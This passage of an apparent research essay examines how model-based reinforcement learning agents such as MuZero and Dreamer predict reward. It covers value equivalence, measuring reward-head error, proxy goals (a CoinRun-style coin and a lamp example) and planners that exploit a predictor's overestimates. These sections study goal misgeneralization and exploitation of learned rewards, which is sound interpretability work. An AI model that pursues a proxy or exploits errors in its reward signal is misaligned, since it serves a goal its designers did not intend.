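MuZero's values do not show which positions it pursues for their own sake. A value near 1 can mean that the game is won or that such positions nearly always lead to a win. Someone who knows the rules can tell the two apart by checking whether the game is over, but that knowledge comes from outside the agent. Describing winning as MuZero's end and strong positions as means to it explains well how the values arose, but the trained network does not need to represent that distinction.

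### Value equivalence

How much does training of this kind leave open? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise way to ask. They treat a model as a pair, a reward function r and a transition function p. With a policy π and a discount γ, a model defines a Bellman operator, which takes any function v that gives each state a number and returns an updated function:

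T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ·v(S′) ]

Here A is an action drawn from the policy and S′ is the state that follows. The updated number is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted v of S′. Repeating the update turns any starting function into v_π, the true value function of the policy.

Two models, m and m̃, are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same updates:

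T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify as value-equivalent. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model qualifies. Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity would do better with smaller sets, so that it can use its capacity to model what its planning needs. They also prove that the usual method, which picks the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available.

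Their second paper drops the choice of functions altogether. A model is proper value equivalent, as Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define it, if every policy in the set is worth the same in the model as in the environment:

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

Many different models can meet this condition even when Π contains every policy. Any policy that is optimal in one of them is also optimal in the environment, so someone who only wants the agent to play well has no reason to choose between them. The choice does matter for finding out which outcomes the agent's model assigns reward to.

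### Two models that agree on every value

Take two states, s1 and s2, with one action in each, which is to leave. The discount is 0.9.

| | Leaving s1 | Leaving s2 | Value of s1 | Value of s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | Pays 0, leads to s2 | Pays 1, ends | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 |
| Rival model | Pays 0.9, ends | Pays 1, ends | 0.9 | 1 |

There is only one policy, and both models give it the same values, so the rival is proper value equivalent to the true model. With either model, an agent choosing whether to start in s1 or s2 would choose s2. But in the true model s1 has value only because it leads to s2, while in the rival leaving s1 gives a reward itself and never leads to s2. Someone who inferred the agent's final ends from the rival's reward function would include s1 among them.

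The rival model treats a means as an end, but this doesn't make its planning any worse. In the example from Marklund and colleagues, the same kind of mistake was disastrous because the agent could collect the mistaken reward again on every step. The rival model cuts the link to s2 when it adds the reward, so it never counts the same reward of 1 twice.

The definitions show what would expose it. Applied to v_π, which is 0.9 at s1, 1 at s2 and 0 after the end, both Bellman operators return 0.9 for s1: the true model gives 0 + 0.9 × 1, and the rival gives 0.9 + 0.9 × 0. Now add the zero function, which gives every state the number 0. The second part of the update vanishes and only the reward is left:

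T_π[0](s) = E[ r(s, A) ]

The true model returns 0 for s1 and the rival returns 0.9, so they are no longer value equivalent. In general, adding the zero function forces a model to give the right expected reward for each policy in the set. If, for every action in every state, the set contains a policy that is certain to take that action, the model must give the right reward for each action. In this example, the two functions together also fix where s1 leads, because with its reward held at 0, the next state must have a value of exactly 1, and only s2 does.

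One result in the 2020 paper would rule out the rival if it held in general, but it needs an extra condition. Grimm and colleagues state that two models that are value equivalent for a set of functions are also value equivalent for every linear combination of those functions. Models that are value equivalent for v_π would then also be value equivalent for the zero function, which is zero times v_π, and s1 and s2 are a counterexample to this. The statement holds if the models share a reward function, as they do in the part of the analysis that takes the reward as known, or if the coefficients add up to 1.

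Considering more policies can also expose the rival, though not always. If s2 has a second exit with reward 0, a policy that takes it makes s2, and therefore s1, worth 0 in the true model, while the rival still gives s1 a value of 0.9. A model that confuses value with reward goes undetected only where the later value is the same under all the policies considered. This is a problem for a learning agent because its policies become more alike as it improves, so its recent experience does less to distinguish states that give reward from states that only lead to it.

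### What MuZero's reward loss adds

In Atari, MuZero's reward loss trains the model to match the reward at each recorded step, as value equivalence for the zero function would require. If the model predicts a reward of 0.9 for leaving a state and the environment returns 0, the loss pushes the prediction towards 0. Grimm and colleagues (2021) argue that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training minimizes an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. They modified MuZero based on this connection, which gave a small but significant improvement on Atari.

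In a deterministic environment, there should be such a bound because the error in a total cannot exceed the sum of the errors in its parts. Proper value equivalence requires only the total to be correct, meaning the predicted rewards over a few steps plus the discounted value of the state they reach. The rival's reward for leaving s1 is 0.9 too high and its discounted value for the next state is 0.9 too low, so the errors cancel and the total is correct. MuZero's loss penalizes each error separately. A MuZero agent trained with the reward loss therefore has to meet a stricter standard than proper value equivalence, and its reward output is a more sensible place to look for final ends than its value function.

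The stricter standard applies only to steps that the agent has recorded. Suppose s1 has a second exit that the agent has never tried. No recorded reward constrains g's prediction for that exit, so the prediction depends on how the network generalizes from other states. MuZero blocks illegal moves only at the root of its search, where it can query the environment for the legal ones. Deeper in the tree it relies on the policy prior, which, as Schrittwieser and colleagues report, quickly learns not to propose actions that never occur in the training games. A low prior keeps most simulations away from untested predictions, but those predictions may still be wrong, and only experiments can show how accurate MuZero's model is away from its own data.

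On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where scoring the first points takes a long series of correct moves, MuZero averaged 0 and human testers averaged about 4,750. If the agent encountered almost no rewards, a reward predictor that always output 0 would have been almost perfectly accurate on the training data but given the agent nothing to pursue.

### Models that predict only which option wins

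*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further than value equivalence by dropping the transition function. It concerns machine-learning engineering agents that write candidate programs, run each one and keep the best. A single run can take hours, so some of these agents ask a language model to predict how two programs would perform and run only the predicted winner. The paper's "World Reward Model" reads the task, a report on the data and two programs, and outputs the probability that each program would score higher if run, without predicting the run itself.

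A predicted run is computed from the task and the code, which the selector already has, so it adds no evidence about the real run. Lee and colleagues prove that a selector that first predicts the run cannot beat the best possible selector that decides directly from the same inputs. They note that the theorem compares decision rules with the same information, and that because real networks are limited, reasoning step by step about a run may still bring a particular network closer to the best decision.

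Predicting everything can also make the choice between programs worse. Suppose a run's log consists of one bit for success and ten unrelated bits. Program A succeeds with probability 0.8, and each of its other bits is 1 with probability 0.1. Program B succeeds with probability 0.3, and each of its other bits is 1 with probability 0.9. A model limited to one rate per program, fitted to the whole log, gives about 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, so it always ranks B above A. The restriction to one rate is artificial, but it isolates a real danger for world models that must reconstruct everything they observe.

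Lee and colleagues adapted a 9-billion-parameter model to 5,000 pairs of programs labeled by their real test scores. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. Accuracy fell to 71.5% on pairs where it had seen neither program in training, and all 26 tasks appeared in the training data, so part of the advantage comes from familiarity with the programs and tasks. In three existing agents, the model cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, while average scores rose or stayed within 0.01 of their earlier values.

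Lee and colleagues use an example to separate winning from scoring well. One program always scores 0.6. Another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, so it wins more often, but its expected score is only about 0.31. A model trained to predict winners would pick the second program, and a model trained to predict expected reward would pick the first, even if both learned perfectly from the same runs. Their model predicts winners. In ML-Master, one of the three agents, the search used to pass real scores up its tree. With the new model, it passes up the probability of beating the best program so far. This saved time but also changed what the search maximizes. Measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal the change, because it doesn't come from prediction error.

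s1 and s2 are unlikely to be confused in a single comparison between two programs, because the comparison involves no later state. The confusion can return in the search tree, where a program with a poor score may be worth keeping because the agent could turn it into a better one. A model trained on final scores cannot represent that potential.

### What the latent states stand for

Reward predictors score latent states, so a list of high-scoring states is informative only to the extent that we understand what they represent. The image decoders of PlaNet and Dreamer partly show what a latent state represents. MuZero has no decoder, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say that its internal state has no environment semantics attached to it.

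Suppose T1 is painted red on some days and blue on others, and the color does not affect the rewards the agent can earn. Dreamer has to encode the color to reproduce the image, but MuZero's loss does not require this. Grimm and colleagues (2021) prove a related result: if part of the state does not affect the value of any policy, a proper value-equivalent model may assign that part any dynamics. If MuZero's latent state leaves out the color, the agent cannot want to reach the red target, because none of its outputs could depend on whether the target is red or blue.

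MuZero's latent state can also retain the color. In Atari it is a 6-by-6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 9,216 numbers, compared with 27,648 in a single color screen at MuZero's input resolution. That leaves plenty of room for details that play no part in predicting reward. We therefore can't tell from the loss alone what the latent states represent, and have to examine them directly.

Researchers usually examine MuZero's latent states by training a separate decoder to turn them back into observations. *Visualizing MuZero Models*, a 2021 workshop paper, and *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) both study MuZero's learned model. Decoded observations should be treated with caution as evidence about ends. MuZero computes s⁰ from the board, so a clear picture decoded from s⁰ shows only that h preserved the information. The states that g produces after several imagined moves are a better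 test, since a researcher can play the same moves for real and compare the decoded board with the actual one.

Even a perfect picture decoded from the latent state would not show that the reward or value output uses what the picture contains. To test this, the researcher would have to alter the latent state so that the decoded target changes from red to blue, then check whether the predicted reward changes too. If the decoder's errors also train h and g, the latent state is trained to support reconstruction, which the original MuZero did not require, so the researcher is interpreting a different agent.

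### Whether dividing the world is already a way of valuing it

If MuZero's latent states keep mainly what matters for reward, value and the choice of moves, then the distinctions between those states partly describe what the agent pursues. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) goes further in the case of people, arguing that part of what we value lies in how we divide up the situations and options we plan with, and not only in how much reward we attach to them.

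Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now a convinced atheist. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still counts days from sunset. Her explicit values are secular, but Aronowitz concludes that she still values parts of her former life, because the questions she asks reflect her old values. Masha is ambivalent and could resolve this in either direction.

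Aronowitz argues that the way people divide up the world contains information about value that their current explicit rewards do not, and that this information has intelligible causes, such as a person's past, language or culture. She draws on research into how people split a stream of events. In one study, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone in a video changed direction, a point where French also tends to use a new verb. These divisions might only reflect values that lie elsewhere, or they might be part of what valuing is. For humans, she thinks the second explanation fits the evidence better.

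The evidence seems weaker than the conclusion. It shows that people's divisions have sources other than reward, but not that the divisions are values. Someone who starts a new event whenever a walker turns a corner doesn't seem to care about corners. Masha's case requires past values to persist in present divisions, and Aronowitz says she knows of no experiment on whether they do.

Aronowitz's example of Hamza raises a different difficulty. Hamza cares about birds and always picks the option that helps them most, but when he buys windows he compares single with double panes. He knows that visibly coated glass is safer for birds but doesn't think to compare windows by coating. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent if he regularly failed to draw the distinctions that matter to birds. Many people would say that he has made a mistake and that he would be glad to hear about it. Her view allows him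 to restore coherence by caring less about birds, which seems an odd remedy for a mistake in how he compared windows. In its favor, her view can explain how someone might acquire a good reason to care about birds just by learning to notice them. She is unsure whether this verdict is intuitive.

A third difficulty, this one mathematical, is that one set of divisions can suit many different reward functions, as Aronowitz acknowledges. The true model and its rival both divide the world into s1 and s2 but differ on which exits give reward. We can therefore use the divisions to rule out some ends, such as wanting the red target, but not to determine which of the remaining ends the agent has.

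*Goals and the Structure of Experience* builds on the same idea and tries to remove the need for a separate reward function. It defines a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that the goal ranks equally form one "telic state". If you only want to get to the park, six routes count as one state, but if you also want coffee on the way, they split into two states depending on whether they pass the café. Maximizing expected reward is then one of many possible goals. MuZero does something similar in practice, since it is free to merge situations that its predictions do not separate.

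It is less clear that the proposal removes the division between describing and valuing. The telic states are derived from a ranking, and the paper assumes for simplicity that the agent also has a fixed model of its environment, which is a description by any ordinary standard. The description and the ranking are still separate. The paper predicts that agents using telic states would learn some long tasks with rare rewards faster than standard agents. That would be good evidence that telic states are useful, but it would not settle whether they are ends.

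Aronowitz's own test gives a more cautious answer for artificial agents than the one she reaches for humans. She considers a designer who builds robots to work in hedge mazes. The designer fixes the reward and then picks the representation that leads to the best plans, after subtracting a penalty for the computation it requires. A robot that trims hedges needs to represent their height, and one that finds the way out may need only a floor plan. We could guess each robot's job from its representation, but because the reward determined that representation, Aronowitz accepts that such a robot's values lie only in its reward.

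MuZero resembles these robots while its reward stays the same, since the reward, value and policy losses shape its latent states. Aronowitz requires divisions that have a source other than reward and also reveal what the agent values. Dreamer's divisions meet the first requirement because they come mostly from reconstructing images, but for the same reason they reveal little about what the agent values.

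A MuZero agent whose reward changes is a harder case. Suppose its latent states have merged red and blue, and the designer now rewards it only for reaching T1 when T1 is red. Even if we corrected the reward predictor as far as its inputs allow, the agent would still treat the two colors alike until h learned to separate them. During that time, its divisions carry information about the old reward that no one could derive from the new one, as Masha's do. Aronowitz's view and a view that puts all value in reward predict the same moves here, but on Aronowitz's view the old division is part of what the agent still values, while on the other the agent cannot see what it is now rewarded for.

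## Measuring how far the predictor departs from the environment's reward

To use divergences between the predictor and the environment's reward to choose between rival accounts of an agent's ends, researchers first have to measure how often and where the two differ. The simplest method is to run the encoder over real observations from episodes the agent did not train on and compare the reward head's output with the recorded reward at every step. One environment may give a reward of 300 for a success and another 0.01, so some studies divide the error by the spread of the rewards. Even then, the average error over visited states can be very low when the predictor is useless.

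### Why a small average error can hide a missed reward

Take an episode of 1,000 steps with a reward of 1 on a single step and 0 on the rest.

| Predictor | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Outputs 1, but one step too late | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Outputs 1/9 on the rewarded step and the four on either side | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 1 |

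The first predictor is right on 99.9% of steps but would give a planner no reason to prefer one plan over another. The second would guide a planner almost perfectly, yet both averages rank it below the first. A useful report therefore gives separate figures for the share of rewarded steps the predictor identifies, the share of unrewarded steps on which it predicts a reward, and the total reward it predicts for the episode.

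*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that DreamerV3 behaved much like the first predictor. The paper plotted DreamerV3's predicted rewards against the actual ones on four tasks with rare, large rewards. In one, a robot arm had to push a block into a bin, push another off the table and then press a button, with a reward of 300 for each step. Another was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that gives a reward of 1 the first time the player reaches each of 22 achievements. The reward head failed to predict most of the rare rewards. As a result, the robot arm learned the first step and progressed no further, and a simulated wheel loader often dropped its rocks outside the truck.

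Lee and colleagues blame the loss function for the missed rewards. Predicting a reward one step early or late gives a higher loss than predicting none, as the table shows, and the camera images just before and after a reward often look nearly identical. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average reward for that state, so a predictor that cannot tell which of nine steps will give a reward of 1 should settle on 1/9 for each, not 0. Absolute error is lowest at the median, which is 0 for any state that is rewarded less than half the time. That may be why an absolute-error loss made the robot arm's performance significantly worse. A larger reward head made almost no difference. Showing the head more sequences that contained rare rewards helped, but the agents still learned more slowly than with the remedy Lee and colleagues proposed.

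Reward smoothing replaces each recorded reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it. The weights add up to 1, so the total for an episode stays the same, and the agent never sees the original rewards. With smoothing, the reward head caught rewards more often for 15 of the 19 Crafter achievements that the agents reached. This comparison slightly favors smoothing, because a catch meant predicting more than half of the smoothed reward with smoothing, but more than half of the original reward without it. The agents also did better with smoothing on the robot arm, the loader and a hand that turns a block, in three runs of each, and no worse on standard benchmarks where rewards are easy to predict.

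DreamSmooth therefore improves agents by deliberately making the predictor diverge from the environment's reward. With smoothing over nine steps, a block on its way to the bin already earns 1/9 of the reward. A list of the arm's final ends based on the reward head would include those intermediate positions, which earn reward only because the block later reached the bin. Lee and colleagues prove that if the smoothing spreads reward only to later steps, the best policy for the smoothed reward is also best for the original one, so different reward functions can lead to the same behavior, as with the two models of s1 and s2. The proof doesn't cover smoothing that spreads reward to earlier steps, because the reward recorded for approaching the bin then depends on what the policy does next.

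In Crafter, the two smoothing methods that spread reward in both directions improved the predictions but made the agent play worse than unmodified DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues suspected false alarms, since a predictor that has to anticipate rewards will sometimes predict one that never comes. When they tested one-sided versions, spreading reward only to later steps worked best, spreading it both ways came second, and spreading it only to earlier steps was worst. The plots also showed more false alarms wherever the predictor had to anticipate rewards. Choosing a predictor only by the share of rewards it caught would therefore have led to worse play.

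### The small weight of reward in the world model's loss

One reason that reward heads miss so much may be that reward makes up a tiny part of what the world model learns from. A 64-by-64 color image contains 12,288 numbers, and the reward is one. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HarmonyDream*, found that in DreamerV2, the version before DreamerV3, the reward loss was about a hundredth the size of the observation loss. Multiplying the reward loss by 10 or 100 let the agent learn three robot tasks from much less experience. Their method sets the weights automatically:

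L = Σ [ Lᵢ / σᵢ + ln(1 + σᵢ) ], with i standing for observation, reward and dynamics

Each σᵢ is a single learned number that follows the typical size of its loss, so dividing by it brings the losses closer to the same scale. The logarithm stops σᵢ from growing without limit, and the 1 inside it keeps a very small reward loss from getting an enormous weight.

HarmonyDream raised scores on robot tasks by 10 to 69 percentage points. With it, the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time on an assembly task that DreamerV2 failed to learn. Dropping the observation loss altogether made DreamerV2 worse, which fits the finding that DreamerV3 depends mostly on reconstruction. These task scores don't show how much of the gain came from a more accurate reward head. Some of it probably came from better latent states, because a small network could recover the objects' true positions from them more accurately.

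The gains have not carried over everywhere. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) tried the same balancing on an extension of DreamerV3 that adds three losses. The balancing performed as well as fixed weights in Pong but worse in Krull, Boxing and Road Runner.

Dreamer 4 seems exposed to the same problem, since its reward labels are sparse. Hafner and colleagues train the reward head on deliberately corrupted versions of the recorded frames, which may make it more tolerant of flaws in generated ones. But Dreamer 4's low success rate for diamonds could reflect a reward head that rarely detects a diamond, a policy that rarely reaches one, or both. Measuring what share of the labeled successes in held-out recordings the head detects for each task would help distinguish these explanations.

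### How error grows with the depth of a rollout

Planning and training in imagination apply the reward head to imagined latent states, so measuring its accuracy on real observations is not enough. A more relevant test starts from a real state, runs the world model forward k steps with the actions the agent took, and compares the predicted reward at step k with the recorded one.

The measured gap between predicted and received reward depends partly on how the actions are chosen. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) averages the absolute gap between DreamerV3's predicted and received rewards over 16 imagined steps to detect unexpected changes in the environment. The actor chooses its actions from the imagined states, so part of the gap may come from the imagined agent acting differently from the real one. A single average also can't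 show where the error starts to grow. *DWM-RO* (2025) holds the actions fixed. Its world model, of the same type as Dreamer's, controls a radio network that combines satellites with ground stations. The normalized reward error stayed below 0.15 for rollouts of up to five steps and then rose steadily, and the designers set imagined rollouts to five steps. DreamerV3's and PlaNet's rollouts are more than twice as long, but a radio network is too unlike their tasks for us to transfer the figures.

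Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) found a steeper rise with real robots in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*. They trained a robot arm to push a cube by planning seven steps ahead. On 99 held-out episodes, the error in predicted reward, as a share of the reward's spread within an episode, grew from 7% one step ahead to 43% seven steps ahead.

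The robot never receives a reward, so strictly this error is not a departure from the environment's reward. Instead, the robot learns a reward function by telling demonstrations apart from its own attempts. Han and colleagues measured the error by applying that function to both the real frames and the imagined states, so the whole increase comes from the world model's imagined states, not from a mistaken reward function. When they replaced the executed action with another that the planner might have chosen, the one-step error rose by only about 9%. The prediction therefore depended only modestly on what the robot did, which is a weakness for planning because a planner has to compare actions.

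*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates the same two sources in theory and concludes that errors in the reward head add up in proportion to the length of the rollout, while errors in the latent state can add up with its square. If each step pushes the latent state a further δ off course, and the reward head passes that on in full, the total error over H steps is δ + 2δ + … + Hδ, or δ·H(H + 1)/2. For PlaNet's 12 steps that comes to 78δ, compared with 12 times the reward head's own error. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) derives a similar result for robot policies, in which even a head trained well on real observations gives distorted scores on inaccurate imagined ones. Li and colleagues address this problem by training their reward model on predicted latent states.

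For agents that discount future reward, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, bound the gap between a policy's true return and its return in the learned model:

gap ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C·ε_dyn

Here ε_rew is the largest reward error in any state, ε_dyn is the largest one-step error in predicting the next state, and C depends on how sharply the dynamics, rewards and policy respond to small changes. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, the first fraction multiplies the reward error by 333, so reward errors of at most 0.01 could still add up to an error of 3.3 in the return. The bound held in all 525 small test cases, but the median gap was only about 1/65 of the bound. It also applies only where small differences in the state die out fast enough. It is therefore better suited to comparing sources of error than to estimating a particular agent's error.

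### Whether the predictor ranks plans correctly

A planner's choice depends more on how the predictor ranks the targets than on the exact rewards it predicts, so two predictors with the same average absolute error can lead to different choices. At the junction, the reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2. A predictor that is 1.1 too high on both targets outputs 5.1 and 3.1, and the agent still goes to T1. A predictor that is 1.1 too low on T1 and 1.1 too high on T2 outputs 2.9 and 3.1, and the agent goes to T2.

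To measure agreement, a researcher can draw a set of plans from one starting state, score them with the model, run each one in the environment from the same state, and compare the model's ranking with the ranking by actual reward. The most informative figure is often the reward lost by following the plan the model scores highest. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports a small version of this test in a rewritten Crafter, with a world model made of short programs. Each of three scenarios had two plans, such as fighting two zombies at once or gathering wood and making a sword first. The plans took about 18 steps on average. In all three scenarios, the model gave the higher score to the plan that earned more in the real game, a result that random guessing would produce one time in eight. Khan and colleagues supplied the rewards as code, so the test covers the predicted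 events and not a reward predictor.

Their other results show why ranking needs to be measured separately. One model they compared predicted states that needed less than a tenth as many edits to correct as a random model's predictions. But it picked the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the random model.

Rankings can also make a predictor look better than it is. In the cube-pushing study, episodes with a higher average learned reward ended with the cube closer to its goal. But Han and colleagues found correlations of similar size, though in random directions, with 20 untrained reward networks, because almost any function of the camera image depends on where the cube is. Only the direction of the correlation was evidence of learning. Any study that ranks plans or episodes should therefore include untrained networks for comparison. It should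 also test more than a random sample of plans, since searching for high-scoring plans may reveal errors that random sampling misses.

### Noise, gaps and proxies

A predictor can depart from the environment's reward because of noise, because of a gap in its training data, or because it has learned a proxy, a feature that merely accompanied reward. The size of the error does not show which cause is responsible, and each cause has different implications for what the agent's ends are.

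Suppose T1 gives a reward of 3 or 5 at random. A predictor that outputs 4 is off by 1 on every visit, and no predictor could do better on average. Timor and colleagues show that random reward errors that average out to zero leave the expected direction of a standard policy update unchanged, and that using more rollouts reduces the extra variability. More rollouts don't remove a systematic bias that changes the direction of the update. The result on noise assumes a new error each time, but a trained reward head makes the same error whenever it receives the same latent state, so its errors can act as a bias even if they began as noise in the data. Noise in the environment's rewards is no reason to attribute a different end to the agent, because it doesn't steer the agent towards anything else.

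Gaps are errors in states that the training data covers thinly or not at all. Missed rare rewards are at least partly gaps, since showing the head more examples helped. *DreamerV3-XP* (Bierling, 2025) trains several world models and rewards the agent for visiting states where their reward predictions disagree, which sends it towards the gaps. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but agreement is weak evidence that the predictions are right, because every model may output 0 for a reward missing from their training data. It is reasonable to call a gap an error, but someone who locates ends in the predictor would also have to say that the robot arm, whose head missed the reward for its second job, did not have that job as an end. This would rule out one end without identifying another.

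Proxies are harder to detect. Suppose that during training a lamp is lit whenever the agent is at T1 and dark everywhere else.

| Situation | Environment's reward | Predictor that tracks T1 | Predictor that tracks the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| At T1, lamp lit (in training) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Elsewhere, lamp dark (in training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At T1, lamp dark | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Elsewhere, lamp lit | 0 | 0 | 4 |

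Both predictors have zero error on every state the agent has visited, and they differ only in the last two rows. In a sense this is a gap too, since those two situations are missing from the data, but here the mistakes all follow one feature we can name. If the lamp is easier to see than the target, several separately trained models might all track the lamp and so agree with one another.

A predictor's departure from the environment's reward supports attributing a different end to the agent only when the predictor tracks a proxy. An agent whose predictor tracks the lamp would walk past a dark T1 to reach a lit lamp elsewhere, and "it wants lit lamps" would predict its behavior better than "it wants T1". This evidence is not conclusive, since an agent that wanted reward and falsely believed that lit lamps give reward would do the same.

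Researchers have studied this problem mostly outside world models. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for reward models that learn from human preferences and rely on accidental correlations. It cites CoinRun, a platform game in which agents may learn to run right instead of getting the coin because the coin is always on the right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks for "distinguishing" levels, which separate the proxy goal from the true one, and trains agents on them. This requires a reward signal that is reliable in those levels, and the paper acknowledges that it may not be in practice. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a Pong agent that steers by its opponent's paddle and misses the ball when the opponent is hidden. This fault is in the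 agent's policy, and it looks like a mistake about how to return the ball rather than a different goal.

The nearest case in a world-model agent comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained DreamerV2 agents on a fixed set of 250,000 recorded steps of a task in which a robot arm must pull up a lever. Some agents were trained with the usual weight on the reward loss and others with 100 times that weight. The researchers then gave each model the first 15 frames of an episode in which the arm failed to lift the lever, and had it predict the next 35. The model with the usual weight had learned a spurious link between the arm's movements and the lever's, and it predicted both the wrong motion and the wrong rewards. The model with the larger weight avoided these errors.

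The first model's error could lie entirely in its predicted motion, which would make it an error about the world. Its imagined lever moved when the real one did not, and a reward head that correctly rewards a lifted lever would give a high score to an imagined lift. The high score therefore doesn't show that the model rewarded arm movement. Ma and colleagues illustrate the error with only one chosen episode, although their tests of how well the latent states encode object positions are consistent with it.

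A search found no experiment that isolates a proxy in the reward predictor of a world-model agent, though one looks fairly simple to run. A researcher could train DreamerV3 on CoinRun levels with the coin always on the right, then move the coin, feed real frames from the new levels to the encoder, and record the reward head's output at the coin and at the far right. Using real frames would keep errors in the imagined motion out of the result. If the head predicted reward at the far right and none at the coin, the researcher could check whether the actor also ran past the coin.

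## Checking whether planning exploits the predictor's errors

A planner compares many plans and acts on those with the highest predicted reward. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the predictor overestimates its reward, and the planner selects it in either case. The prediction errors on selected plans are therefore likely to be larger than the average error on held-out data, and to be overestimates more often than underestimates.

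### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose an agent compares n plans that are all worth the same, and each predicted score carries an independent error from a normal distribution with mean zero. No single score has a bias, but the highest score belongs to the plan with the luckiest error. A normal error lands more than three standard deviations above zero about once in 740 draws, so among 1,000 plans there is a 74% chance of at least one such error. The expected size of the largest error, in standard deviations, is

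E[max] = n · ∫ x · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that one error falls below x. If every plan is really worth 2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the winning plan looks like this:

| Plans compared | Overestimate in standard deviations | Predicted score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1.5 | 2.77 |
| 100 | about 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 1,000 | about 3.2 | 3.62 |

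The agent loses nothing here, since all the plans are equally good. It loses reward when the predictor is more accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose 990 familiar plans have prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten unfamiliar plans have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and are each worth 1 less than the familiar plans. On average, the highest predicted reward among the familiar plans is about 0.32 above their true value, and the highest among the unfamiliar plans is about 0.54 above that same value (1.54 − 1). The agent picks an unfamiliar plan about 62% of the time and loses 1 each time it does.

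Real planners are less exposed than this. Similar plans pass through similar imagined states, so their errors tend to be similar, and an error shared by all plans shifts every score without changing the ranking. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all plans, the best of 1,000 is too high by 2.3 standard deviations instead of 3.2. PlaNet is also protected because it refits its distribution to the best 100 sequences with equal weight instead of executing the best-scoring plan, so one plan with far too high a score counts for only a hundredth of the new average. Olesen and colleagues' racing car lacks this second protection because it takes the first action of the single best plan.

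To check for the effect, a researcher can record the predicted return of each plan the agent executes and subtract the return it then receives. Doing the same for plans drawn at random from the same starting points shows how much the model overestimates returns in general. The difference between the two gaps is the part that comes from selection.

### Where MuZero's model is accurate

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model stays accurate for actions unlike those the agent usually takes. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander with no randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout (though a settings table in the appendix lists ten random seeds for Breakout). They saved each agent at several stages of training.

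Their measure takes a state and a sequence of actions and compares two discounted sums, one of the rewards u that the environment returns for those actions and one of the rewards r that the model predicts:

error = | (u₁ + γ·u₂ + γ²·u₃ + …) − (r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …) |

He et al. call this the value prediction error, although it depends only on the predicted rewards and the latent states they are predicted from, not on the value function.

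When the agent's own policy chose the actions, the error was close to zero for short sequences and grew with length, up to the lengths the models had trained on (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). He and colleagues then scored every possible action sequence from states the agents had visited, using sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 in total) and four in the other two environments. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent's policy was to produce them. In all three environments, the error was higher for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become stronger with training, possibly because the policy had become more deterministic.

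In another comparison, models saved early in training evaluated the same agent's later policies very inaccurately in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This is a problem for planning, which is meant to find a better policy before the agent has tried it.

To see how this affects search, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model, so that value estimates came only from the model. They ran the search with the trained policy prior and again with a uniform prior, which favors no action. They also ran both versions on the true simulator.

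| Environment | Search in the learned model without the prior | Search in the learned model with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Some success, well below the same search on the simulator | Beat the prior alone, given enough simulations, but by little compared with the simulator |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Same as in Cart Pole |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations but never beat the prior alone |

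These results do not quite show that search exploits overestimates. The errors are absolute values, so a model that underrated every good plan would produce the same curves. The failure in Breakout is also weaker evidence about the model than the failure in Lunar Lander, because removing the prior hurt search in the learned model more than search on the simulator in Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, but not in Breakout. The test also disables a component that a normal MuZero agent uses. With the value network in place, search beat the prior alone throughout training in all three environments, although some of that gain may come from the value network rather than the model.

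### The prior as a restraint

He and colleagues propose that the prior, besides saving time, keeps the search mostly where the model is reliable, because the prior learns to match the agent's past choices and the model is most accurate on those choices. They checked this only in Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, where the model's errors were smaller on the trajectories the search explored with the prior than on those it explored without it.

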